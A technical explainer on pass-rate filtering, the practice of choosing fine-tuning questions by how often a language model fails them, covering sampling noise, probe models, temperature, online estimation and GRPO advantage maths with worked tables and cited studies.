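# Selecting training questions by how often a model fails them: method, effects and risks

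## What pass-rate filtering is and where it came from

Pass-rate filtering is a way of choosing which questions to train a language model on. Developers use it in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to particular work such as mathematics or programming. They often start with more questions than they want to train on, and the model can already answer many of them. Pass-rate filtering sorts the pool by letting the model try. In its simplest form it has four steps:

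1. Have the model answer every question in the pool several times.
2. Mark each attempt right or wrong.
3. Drop the questions that the model got right every time.
4. Rank the rest by how often the model got them wrong, and train on the questions at the top of the list.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, followed nearly this procedure. They had each model attempt every question five or ten times, then trained on the 10% of questions with the lowest success rates. They did not need a separate step 3, because ranking already puts the questions a model always gets right at the bottom.

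Suppose a developer has a pool of 10,000 mathematics questions and a small model to train. If the model attempts each question eight times, the developer must generate and mark 80,000 answers. Here are invented results for five of the questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Right out of 8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. What is 17 × 6? | 102 | 8 | Drop |
| B. A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. How many minutes does the journey take? | 205 | 7 | Rank 4 |
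| C. How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10, but not by both? | 200 | 3 | Rank 3 |
| D. In how many ways can eight people sit at a round table if two of them refuse to sit together? | 3,600 | 1 | Rank 2 |
| E. How many strings of ten 0s and 1s never have the same digit three times in a row? | 178 | 0 | Rank 1 |

A developer with room for two of these would train on E and D. The ranking doesn't show why the model fails E, which may be too hard for it or may have a wrong answer on file. Luck also affects the order. *ThinkPrior* (2026) tested one model twice on 250 mathematics questions, with 16 attempts at each question per test, and only 119 questions got the same score both times.

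### The terms

The model that attempts the questions is usually the base model, which here means the model just before the fine-tuning in question. Many writers use "base model" only for a model that has learned to predict text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The wider sense is useful here because Pikus and colleagues, for example, started from models that already followed instructions.

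A rollout is one attempt at a question, including any reasoning and the final answer. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that are correct. For question C, the measured pass rate is 3/8, or 0.375. Eight rollouts only estimate the true pass rate, which is the share the model would get right in the long run.

The answer key is the stored reference answer to a question, and the grader is whatever compares a rollout with it. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Pikus and colleagues used a program that extracts the final number from a rollout and checks whether it exactly matches the key. When a task has no single right answer, a second language model can grade the rollout against a list of criteria.

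A model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time because its text is generated partly at random. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At 1.0, the value Pikus and colleagues chose, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. One different token early on can change the whole solution. On question C, one rollout may correctly subtract the multiples of 30 twice and reach 200, while another subtracts them once and reaches 233.

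Pass-rate filtering can come before either of two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies an answer or a worked solution with each question and trains the model to be more likely to produce that text. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts, an automatic grader checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLVR as a loop of sampling several answers to several questions, adjusting the model towards the correct answers, and repeating with the same questions. According to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, the name RLVR first appeared in the November 2024 paper on the Tülu 3 models.

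### Why developers filter

One reason for filtering is to save computing time. RLVR needs fresh rollouts throughout training, and these are slow to produce. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements in which rollouts take roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time of a training step. The paper's own measurements, from a workload with shorter answers, are 49% and 58%. Much of that time can be wasted, because GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common RLVR algorithm, learns by comparing several attempts at the same question and learns nothing when all of them succeed or all fail. Gholipour and colleagues calculate that if a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight attempts will be uniform. Each of those groups takes as much computing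 time to generate as a useful one.

The argument that filtering saves compute is weaker for SFT. Training on existing text involves no rollouts, so attempting every question eight times may use more compute than the filter saves.

The other reason is that good questions and answers are expensive. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that one company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer specialist questions, which took about two hours each. At $200 per answer, the pool of 10,000 would cost $2 million. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training, says it pays them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average above $85 an hour, according to Fast Company Middle East. Questions that a strong model fails are even scarcer. In autumn 2025, a linguistics expert told The Information that he could write three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model failed, but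 only one or two that its successor, GPT-5, failed.

Filtering does not save money on answer keys, however, because step 2 requires a key for every question before the developer can measure any pass rates. Pikus and colleagues present hardest-first selection as a way to get more from a limited annotation budget, but their procedure also grades every attempt against a known answer. The developer can save money later by commissioning worked solutions only for the questions the model fails, having a second expert check only those questions, or ordering the next batch of questions in topics where the model is weak.

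In some fields, questions are getting cheaper because software can write them. *FrontierSmith* (2026) turned existing programming problems into new open-ended ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on them. That model averaged 634 points on ALE-bench, a programming benchmark. The same model averaged 558 when trained on a human-curated set from a different benchmark, and 657 when trained on ALE-bench's own problems. Where synthetic questions work this well, the better reason to filter is to save computing time.

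### Earlier forms of the idea

Training that concentrates on a model's mistakes is much older than language models. Boosting, which Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund developed in the 1990s, trains a series of simple classifiers. After each round, it gives the examples that the latest classifier got wrong more weight in training the next one.

Hard-example mining comes from computer vision. A face detector has to distinguish faces from an almost unlimited variety of backgrounds, most of them easy to reject. Researchers therefore ran a partly trained detector over images without faces, collected the patches it mistook for faces, and trained it on those. In 2016 Abhinav Shrivastava and colleagues built this selection into training. Their method passes every candidate region of an image through the network but trains the network only on the regions with the largest errors.

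A wrong label also causes errors, and more training does not correct it. To look for such examples, *Dataset Cartography* (2020) trained a text classifier over several passes through a dataset and recorded the probability it gave to each example's labelled answer after each pass. For each example, the average of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence, and their spread is its variability. Plotting confidence against variability divides the dataset into three regions. Easy examples have high confidence and low variability, ambiguous ones have high variability, and hard-to-learn ones have low confidence and low variability, meaning that the classifier consistently gets them wrong.

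Many of the hard-to-learn examples turned out to be bad data. People rechecked examples that the method had flagged as noisy. They found that 67% of those from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, were mislabelled or ambiguous, as were 76% of those from SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

The numbers from dataset cartography do not carry over to today's filters, because cartography followed one classifier as it learned, whereas pass-rate filtering takes repeated samples from a fixed model. The worry that hard examples may be faulty remains. In an experiment in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code chose training data for a model that reads images by picking the 10,000 examples with the highest error from a pool of 50,000. The model's overall score rose, but its score on reading text in images fell by 13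 points. In its log, the agent attributed the drop to corrupt examples among the high-error picks and named dataset cartography as the next thing to try.

### Current practice

Filtering by pass rate is now routine in RLVR. Lambert describes the usual version, in which developers sample perhaps 16 answers to each question from the starting model and keep the questions it solves 20–80% of the time. Lambert's list of models that used such filtering, all reported in 2025, includes ByteDance's Seed-Thinking 1.5, Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model, Xiaomi's MiMo, Skywork OR-1, INTELLECT-2 and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Lambert warns that the list is partial, since developers may use a technique without reporting it.

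The 20–80% rule is middle-band selection, which discards the hardest questions as well as the easiest, unlike the hardest-first ranking in the four steps above. Recipes from 2026 use still other cutoffs. *TACO* and *Act Wisely* deal with models that use tools, *When Should a VLM Look?* with a model that can zoom in on part of an image, and *Turing LLM Post-Training* with a language model named Turing. Their rules produce quite different training sets when applied to questions A to E.

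| Recipe | Attempts | Questions to keep | From A–E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | 5 or 10 | The 10% with the lowest pass rates | E first, then D |
| *TACO* | 8 | All except those with 8 right | B, C, D, E |
| *Act Wisely* | 8 | Those with 1 to 7 right | B, C, D |
| *When Should a VLM Look?* | 8 | Those with 1 to 7 right, and a random half of those with 8 | B, C, D, perhaps A |
| *Turing LLM Post-Training* | 4 or more | Those with at least two right and two wrong | C |
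| Lambert's usual band | 16, for example | Those with 20–80% right | C |

The rules differ most on Question E. Hardest-first selection ranks it first, *TACO*'s rule keeps it, and the other four discard it.

*Vela* (October 2026) uses the method outside RLVR, with scores between 0 and 1 instead of right-or-wrong marking. It aims to teach a model to understand people from records of what they did on a social media platform. For this, *Vela* built 100,000 tasks, such as predicting which products a user would go on to buy. The model to be trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, answered each task four times, and a much larger model helped to score the answers. *Vela* kept the tasks with a mean score from 0.2 to 0.8. The larger model then wrote four solutions to each of these tasks, and the best one went into the SFT data only if it beat the mean score from the filtering stage. About 75,000 tasks passed both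 tests.

Training on them raised the model's score on the authors' own benchmark from 51.5 to 63.0. That gain came from the whole recipe, including the solutions from a stronger model, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

Graded scores also make a middling mean ambiguous. A mean of 0.5 could come from two perfect answers and two worthless ones, or from four half-right answers. *PrismaCoder* (2026), a recipe for models that write code from images and text, addresses this by scoring five attempts at each of 20,000 tasks per domain and keeping the 5,000 tasks whose scores varied most.

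### Filtering once or throughout training

All the recipes so far are offline, meaning that the developer measures pass rates and fixes the selection before training. But pass rates change as the model learns. A model that gets Question C right three times out of eight at the start may get it right all eight times a few hundred steps later, and then the question teaches it nothing more. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) compared ways of tracking difficulty during training and found that estimates made once at the start soon went out of date.

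Online filtering repeats the selection during training, using the current model. Lambert lists Kimi 1.5, Magistral, Llama-Nemotron and Hunyuan-TurboS among the models whose developers filtered online or used related methods, such as saving harder questions for later. INTELLECT-2 and MiMo appear on both the offline and online lists, since a developer can filter the questions before training and keep adjusting the selection during it.

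The best-known online method is dynamic sampling, used in DAPO, a variant of GRPO. It generates rollouts for more questions than it needs, discards the uniform groups (those whose rollouts all pass or all fail), and continues until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Gholipour and colleagues point out that this takes more computation as the model improves, because more of the groups are uniform. In the comparison of tracking methods, measuring every question afresh added 45–48 hours of computation.

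Some methods use less computation by estimating the pass rate. *FADE* (2026) describes some that predict difficulty from a question's text and others that use the rewards the model earned on that question earlier in training. GRESO, which uses past rewards to decide which questions to skip, needed up to 3.35 times fewer rollouts without reducing the trained model's quality, according to results cited by Gholipour and colleagues.

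Fresh pass rates do not guarantee a better model. *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) compared several filters on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without filtering, the model averaged 0.326 across three tests. The paper's own method, which rescores the questions at every training step, raised the average to 0.379, but Reinforce-Rej, an online method that rejects questions outright, lowered it to 0.294. Filters applied once before training gave small gains that levelled off during training.

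## Measuring how often a model fails each question

A measured pass rate is an estimate from a small sample. If a model's true pass rate on a question is p and its attempts are independent, the number of correct answers in k attempts follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly x correct answers is C(k, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ, where C(k, x) is the number of ways to choose which x attempts succeed. Filtering depends most on the two extreme outcomes, which are that every attempt is right, with probability pᵏ, or every attempt is wrong, with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.

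Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true pass rate on a question. The model answered Question C correctly three times out of eight, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 69%. It failed Question E all eight times, but a model with a true pass rate of 31% would also do that about one time in 20.

### The example pool

Suppose the pool of 10,000 questions contains four groups. The model nearly always solves questions in the first group, solves those in the second half of the time, and rarely solves those in the third. It never passes the 500 questions in the fourth group, because 300 have wrong answer keys and 200 are too hard for it. The formulas give the expected results of eight attempts at each question.

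| Questions | True pass rate | Right all 8 times | Wrong all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 3,317 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 1,500 | 0.1 | 0 | 646 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| **All 10,000** | | **3,329** | **1,157** |

(The last column does not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Dropping every question with a perfect score removes about 3,329 questions but leaves a third of the easiest group in the pool. Another 1,157 questions are zero-pass, with no correct rollout in the sample, though the model can solve more than half of them.

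These totals depend heavily on the number of attempts, k. The next table varies only k, using the same questions and model.

| Attempts per question | Total rollouts | Right every time | Right at least 87.5% of the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40,000 | 4,260 | 4,260 | 1,672 |
| 8 | 80,000 | 3,329 | 4,819 | 1,157 |
| 16 | 160,000 | 2,201 | 4,792 | 778 |
| 32 | 320,000 | 969 | 4,898 | 552 |
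| 64 | 640,000 | 188 | 4,978 | 502 |

When the model attempts each question 64 times, dropping the questions it always gets right removes only 188. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time will usually fail it at least once in 64 attempts, so the rule keeps that question. More attempts measure the failure rate more accurately but make this rule worse at removing easy questions, because "always correct" becomes a stricter standard as the number of attempts (k) grows.

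A fractional threshold is safer. If the developer drops questions with a measured pass rate of at least 87.5%, the number dropped stays between about 4,800 and 5,000 for every k of 8 or more in the table. With this threshold, more attempts reduce mistakes. The rule wrongly drops about 105 questions that the model solves only half the time at k = 8, and about six at k = 16. It fails at k = 4 because the only score of at least 87.5% is four out of four.

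Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, give an example of a misleading perfect score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight rollouts per question and randomly picked two questions whose latest pass rate was 1. Over 32 attempts, the model averaged 1.0 on one and 0.6875 on the other. A model with a true pass rate of 0.6875 on a question gets eight out of eight about 5% of the time, so a pool of thousands of questions can contain many such cases.

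### How well difficulty labels repeat

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied how many attempts a developer needs before a second measurement would pick out the same hard questions. They compared sets of questions by Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no questions in common.

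Suppose a developer measures the example pool twice, with eight attempts per question each time, and lists the zero-pass questions from each measurement. Each list has about 1,157 questions. About 778 questions are on both lists and 1,537 are on at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 778/1,537, or 0.51. About half of the listed questions appear on only one list, even though the model has not changed.

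In general, a question with true pass rate p has some probability q of being labeled "hard". It gets that label in both of two independent measurements with probability q², and in at least one with probability 2q − q². The predicted similarity is the sum of q² over all questions in the pool, divided by the sum of 2q − q² over the same questions.

To apply this, Chakma and colleagues needed to know how true pass rates were distributed. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 128 times on each of 1,023 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and labelled a question hard if its pass rate was at most 0.1. Even 128 attempts leave some noise, and treating the measured rates as exact would make the labels look more stable than they are. They therefore used a statistical method that estimates the distribution of true rates behind the noisy ones. These are the predictions:

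| Attempts per question | Predicted Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.81 |
| 64 | 0.84 |
| 128 | 0.88 |

The predictions for 40 and 64 attempts were fixed before any answers were generated to test them. The measured similarities were 0.85 and 0.87, both about 0.03 higher than predicted and within the stated margins of error. Reaching a similarity of 0.90 would take a projected 242 attempts per question, and 0.95 would take 2,111, though both figures extrapolate beyond the 128 attempts used to make the projections. For a pool of 10,000 questions, 242 attempts per question would total about 2.4 million.

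Other developers should not copy these numbers, because the number of attempts needed depends on the pool. Labels are unstable mainly for questions whose failure rates are near the threshold, so a pool with few such questions needs fewer attempts. Chakma and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation for each model, pool and threshold. If the budget is too small for stable labels, they advise carrying the uncertainty into later analysis.

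The number of correct answers must be whole, so a threshold of "at most 10% correct" allows none in eight attempts, one in ten, and still only one in 19. The rule therefore becomes stricter between 10 and 19 attempts, and the predicted similarity falls slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72, even though the number of attempts nearly doubles. A developer should work out how many correct answers a threshold allows before choosing k.

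#### Spending a fixed budget

Chakma and colleagues advise pooling all attempts into one estimate when the number of attempts is fixed. They compared two ways of using 128 attempts per question. The first applied the threshold once, to all 128. The second split the attempts into four blocks of 32 and called a question hard only if it fell below the threshold in every block. When they repeated each procedure, the single estimate selected more similar sets of questions (similarity 0.88) than the four blocks did (0.79).

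Requiring four separate "hard" verdicts favours questions far below the threshold, because a question just below it will probably land above it in at least one block.

The same problem affected an earlier finding by Chen, He and Zhao (2026), who had identified "unlearnable" questions, which a model sometimes solves but barely improves on during training. They combined labels from five training runs and excluded any question that earned no reward in at least one run. Chakma and colleagues applied this rule to 292 hard questions and got 74 unlearnable ones. When they excluded only questions that earned no reward in all five runs, they got 228. Any single run gave between 145 and 150.

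Most of the disagreement between runs came from random variation in sampling. With 32 attempts per question, two measurements of the same model had a similarity of 0.80, only slightly higher than the 0.75 between separately trained models. The exclusion rule removed 218 questions as never rewarded, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts.

The learning effect itself partly survived. The "unlearnable" questions did improve, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones.

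Noisy labels may do less harm to training than to claims about particular questions. Chakma and colleagues also trained models with two definitions of difficulty. One definition removed 5% of the usable training signal and the other 28%, but accuracy on unseen questions differed by less than one percentage point. The experiment was too small to show that the definitions work equally well, but it gives no reason to run hundreds of attempts per question just to choose a training set.

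### Which model attempts the questions

The probe model is the model whose rollouts are used to calculate pass rates. It is usually the base model, because a pass rate describes one model's performance on one question. A weaker probe makes the whole question pool look harder and may never solve questions that the base model could learn from.

*Magistral* (2025), the AI company Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, describes a way round this problem. The developers started the difficulty filter with 501,000 mathematics problems and made two passes:

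1. Mistral Large 2, an existing model, attempted each problem 16 times. The developers removed problems it never solved or solved too often.
2. They trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning. This stronger model then attempted the whole original set 16 times per problem, including everything removed in the first pass.

In its second pass, *Magistral* again removed the easiest and the unsolved problems, along with some whose answer keys were suspect, and kept 38,000. According to the paper, the first pass alone would have discarded many hard but valid problems as unsolvable. The second pass took a lot of compute, since 16 attempts at each of 501,000 problems is about eight million rollouts, and training the probe took more.

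A stronger probe helps separate difficult questions from impossible ones, but its pass rates do not describe the base model. In the example pool, the probe might solve some of the 200 questions that the base model cannot solve. Those questions would then look usable, although the base model would still fail them every time.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used two probes for a different reason. They wanted a small, hard set for supervised fine-tuning and worried that one model's rare mistake could keep an easy question in the set. They tested each question on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model they planned to train, and removed the question if either model answered it correctly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the answers against the reference solutions. This reduced the pool from 51,581 questions to 24,496.

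Suppose each probe answers a question once and has a 95% chance of getting it right. One probe would let the question through one time in 20. Two would let it through one time in 400 if their mistakes were independent, but models from the same family probably share some weaknesses, so the true rate is probably higher. The rule also discards many questions of medium difficulty. If each probe has a 50% chance of success, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, again assuming independence. The rule suits a developer who wants only hard questions, but it is a poor way to find questions that the model sometimes solves.

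Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, trained models that search the web, read pages and run code. For most questions they used the model itself as the probe. Attempts at web questions were expensive, so they had a separate strong model answer each one 32 times from memory. They kept the questions with a pass rate below 0.3. This removes questions that need no search, but it does not measure how hard the answer is to find online. An obscure fact on the first page of search results would still count as difficult.

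### Temperature, token limit and answer format

A model's pass rate can change with settings such as temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures below 1.0 therefore shift probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

Lower temperatures tend to push pass rates towards 0% or 100%. Suppose success on a question depends on a single token, which the model gets right 10% of the time at temperature 1.0. At 0.6, it gets the token right only 2.5% of the time, and the chance of failing all eight attempts rises from 43% to 82%. If the model gets the token right 90% of the time at 1.0, its pass rate rises to 97.5% at 0.6. At temperature 0, the model picks the most likely token every time, so repeated attempts add almost no information.

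Training temperatures vary between projects. Kong and colleagues generated their training rollouts at 1.0, while Deng and colleagues used 0.8 for one model and 1.0 for another. A developer filtering questions for RLVR should measure failure rates at the temperature planned for training, since the filter is meant to predict the training rollouts.

The token limit matters because a model that runs out of tokens before giving an answer fails the question. Long solutions are the most affected, and hard questions tend to need them. Chakma and colleagues first allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, which cut off 9.6% of attempts. Raising the limit to 5,120 reduced this to 3.2% but hardly changed the set of hard questions. The sets from the two limits had a similarity of 0.90, about the same as sets from two measurements with the same limit.

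The token limit distorted the results far more for a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 1,024 tokens, the grader could not extract an answer from 79% of the model's attempts, and two thirds of the questions counted as hard. Chakma and colleagues excluded this model from their evidence because the result mostly reflected the limit. A developer can catch such problems by separately counting wrong answers, cut-off answers and answers the grader could not find.

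Answer format can cause failures too. "7! − 2 × 6!" is a correct answer to Question D because it equals 3,600, but a program that looks for an exact match would mark it wrong. *Magistral*'s grader uses mathematical software to recognise equivalent expressions. During training, however, an answer without the required tags around the reasoning, or without the final result in a marked box, earns zero and is not graded further. With rules like these, a model that has not yet learned the format will appear to fail questions it can solve. Clear instructions in the prompt, or a short round of training on the format before measuring, make the pass rates more informative.

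### Stopping early

Some filters can decide whether to keep a question before the model has made every attempt. As Deng and colleagues point out, one success shows that a question's pass rate is above zero. They kept questions with one to 15 successes out of 16 for their first model, and one to six out of eight for their second. Under the second rule, once the model has one success and two failures, further attempts cannot change the decision to keep the question.

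Suppose the developer of the example pool wants to keep questions with one to seven successes out of eight attempts, and stops sampling a question once it has both a success and a failure. Questions with a true pass rate of 0.5 then need about three attempts on average, those with a rate of 0.95 need nearly seven, and the 500 that the model never passes need all eight. This reduces the total from 80,000 rollouts to about 55,600 and keeps exactly the same questions.

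The saving is larger for zero-pass questions, which the model fails on all 64 attempts. The developer can give every question eight attempts, then give 56 more only to the 1,157 that the model has not yet solved. This takes about 145,000 rollouts instead of 640,000 and finds the same 502 questions.

Early stopping works for deciding whether to keep or drop a question, but it makes rankings by difficulty unreliable. If a model happens to solve a question on its second attempt and the developer stops there, the score is one out of two, even if the true pass rate is 10%. Hardest-first selection therefore needs the same number of attempts for every question it compares. Early stopping also requires generating attempts in small batches, which may take longer than running all eight at once.

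### Updating the estimates during training

The model changes during training, so old attempts at a question don't accurately measure how often the current model fails it. The developer can use only recent attempts, but a small number of them gives a noisy estimate.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, deal with the noise by smoothing. Their training method generates a small group of rollouts, typically eight or 16, each time it uses a question. An epoch is one pass through the training set. After each one, the method updates the question's estimate as follows:

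new estimate = α × old estimate + (1 − α) × latest pass rate

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past results get. If the true pass rate stays fixed and α is 0.8, an estimate from eight attempts per epoch eventually becomes about as precise as one from 72 fresh attempts.

Smoothing adds almost no computation or storage, because it reuses rollouts that training needs anyway and stores one number per question. However, the estimate lags behind changes in the model. If the estimate for Question C starts at 3/8 and the model suddenly starts answering it correctly every time, the estimate takes six epochs to pass 0.8 with α at 0.8. Luo and colleagues treat questions above that level as easy. With α at 0.5 it takes two epochs, but then an estimate from eight attempts per epoch is only about as precise as one from 24 attempts.

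In the paper's experiments, removing the whole system that adjusts training by difficulty lowered the average score from 79.5% to 74.1%. That comparison did not test the smoothing separately, so it cannot show whether using only the latest pass rate would have worked as well.

Kong and colleagues also use a question's history, but they give every past visit equal weight. At each visit, their method compares the pass rate with the rate predicted from the model's overall ability and the question's record. The average gap is the difficulty score. The two questions with perfect latest scores had different histories. The one that averaged 0.6875 took 25 visits to reach a pass rate of 1, and the other took six.

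Their method averaged 45.9% on six mathematics tests, against 44.1% for random selection. Dynamic sampling reached 45.5% but took 2.33 times as long.

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) stores past rollouts and accounts for their age by giving more weight to those that the current model would be likely to write. Each rollout's weight is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, with limits to stop a few rollouts from dominating. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the wrong rollouts divided by the total weight of all rollouts.

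A question with two correct and two wrong stored rollouts has an estimated failure rate of 0.5 if all four count equally. If the current model is twice as likely as before to write each correct solution and half as likely to write each wrong one, the weights are 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimated failure rate drops to 1/5, or 0.2, without any new rollouts.

When questions have no stored rollouts, Zhou and colleagues have the model attempt 256 reference questions eight times each. They then predict the difficulty of the other questions by comparing their embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, with those of the reference questions. For the example pool, this would take 2,048 rollouts instead of 80,000. The predictions are rough because questions with similar wording can differ in difficulty.

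Reweighting requires the developer to store complete answers and their probabilities, then run the current model over the answers to recalculate those probabilities. This usually takes less computing time than writing new answers, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. If every stored answer to a question is wrong, the estimated failure rate is 1 whatever the weights, so the developer still needs new attempts to find a first success.

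Zhou and colleagues checked several estimators against eight fresh rollouts per question. Two fresh measurements differed by about 0.17, which is a practical limit on any estimator's accuracy. The existing methods included using the previous pass rate, comparing embeddings and asking the model to judge difficulty. Their errors averaged more than 0.25 and began to grow after about 40 training steps. The reweighted estimate was the most accurate, with an error close to 0.17.

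Better estimates generally sped up training but made little difference to the final result. When Zhou and colleagues used each method only to choose questions near a 50% failure rate, their own estimator gave a final score of 69.8% on 500 MATH questions. Asking the model to judge difficulty, which was much less accurate, also gave 69.8%, and random selection gave 67.4%.

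## How pass rate determines what each question teaches

Zhou and colleagues aimed for a 50% failure rate because GRPO learns by comparing right answers with wrong ones, and such questions supply plenty of both. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO as a cheaper replacement for PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO takes that prediction from a group of answers to the same question. Each answer gets a score, called its advantage:

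advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

### Scoring a group of eight

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model got Question D right once in eight attempts, so the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or 0.331. The correct answer scores (1 − 0.125)/0.331 = +2.65. Each wrong answer scores (0 − 0.125)/0.331 = −0.38.

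If four of the eight answers are right, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each correct answer then scores +1 and each wrong answer −1.

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so software adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model therefore learns nothing from the rewards on Questions A and E, which have eight and zero correct answers. In the original GRPO, these groups still incur a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

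If a share p of the answers is correct, each correct answer scores √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one scores −√(p/(1 − p)) (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

| Correct out of 8 | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer | Sum of positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 2.65 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 3.46 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 4.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 3.46 |
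| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success and strongly penalises a rare failure. But a lone success is only one answer, so the positive scores add up to less than in an evenly split group. (The negative scores always add up to the same amount with the opposite sign.)

### How often a question gives a mixed group

A question with true pass rate p gives a mixed group of N rollouts with probability 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ. For groups of eight, this is 0.99 at p = 0.5 but 0.34 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. With 64 rollouts, the number Shao and colleagues used, the probability at 0.05 or 0.95 rises to 0.96, but each question takes eight times as many rollouts.

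In the example pool, one group of eight for each of the 10,000 questions gives about 5,514 mixed groups. Of these, 2,977 come from the 3,000 questions with a pass rate of 0.5, 1,683 from the 5,000 easy questions, and 854 from the 1,500 hard ones. None come from the 500 questions that the model never passes.

Questions with pass rates near 50% give mixed groups more often, and those groups also tend to have larger total scores. As a result, a question with a 50% pass rate produces, on average, about four times as much total positive score as one with a 5% or 95% pass rate.

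The scores do not fully determine how much the model changes. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) show that the strength of a GRPO update on one question is √(p(1 − p)) multiplied by the difference between the change that would make the model's correct answers more likely and the change that would make its wrong answers more likely. This difference varies from question to question, and may be small even at p = 0.5 if the right and wrong solutions are nearly identical.

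The square root was still a useful guide in experiments by Mahrooghi and colleagues. They trained a small model to predict it from a question's text, then trained larger models mostly on the questions with the highest predicted values. Across five models, accuracy on a large mathematics dataset was 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps.

### Hard and easy questions over time

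The mixed-group formula and the total score are both the same for a pass rate of p as for 1 − p, so neither gives a reason to prefer a question with a 5% pass rate to one with a 95% pass rate in a single GRPO update.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, found a distortion in the scores that is also symmetrical. A mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125, even if the true pass rate is 0.05. A rare success therefore looks less exceptional than it is, scoring at most +2.65 instead of the +4.36 that the true pass rate would give. The penalty for a rare failure on an easy question is too small by the same amount.

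Yang and colleagues corrected for this by giving hard questions more weight, which improved results on five mathematics tests. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also raises the scores of rare correct answers to hard questions. Both methods favor hard questions in a way that ordinary GRPO does not.

The better argument for hard questions is that they become more useful in later updates, as the model improves. If training raises a hard question's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.15, its chance of producing a mixed group of eight answers rises from 0.34 to 0.73. If training raises an easy question's pass rate from 0.95 to 0.99, that chance falls from 0.34 to 0.08, and the model soon has little left to learn from it. The hard question's pass rate also has much more room to rise.

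Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, saw this shift in practice. At each step, they trained on questions that the current model solved 20–80% of the time. The selected questions stayed at about the same difficulty for the model in training, but later batches were harder for the original model. Questions that had been too hard at the start had moved into the 20–80% range.

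Improvement is not guaranteed, however. Mroueh proves that GRPO raises the pass rate above its starting value, but the proof assumes an idealised version of training and a starting rate above zero. Pass rates on some questions, which Chen, He and Zhao call "unlearnable", improve only slowly.

### The theoretical case for a 50% pass rate

Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to choose middling questions. They consider training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each question, they calculate the divergence between the starting model and the ideal model under this objective, and conclude:

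KL divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²)

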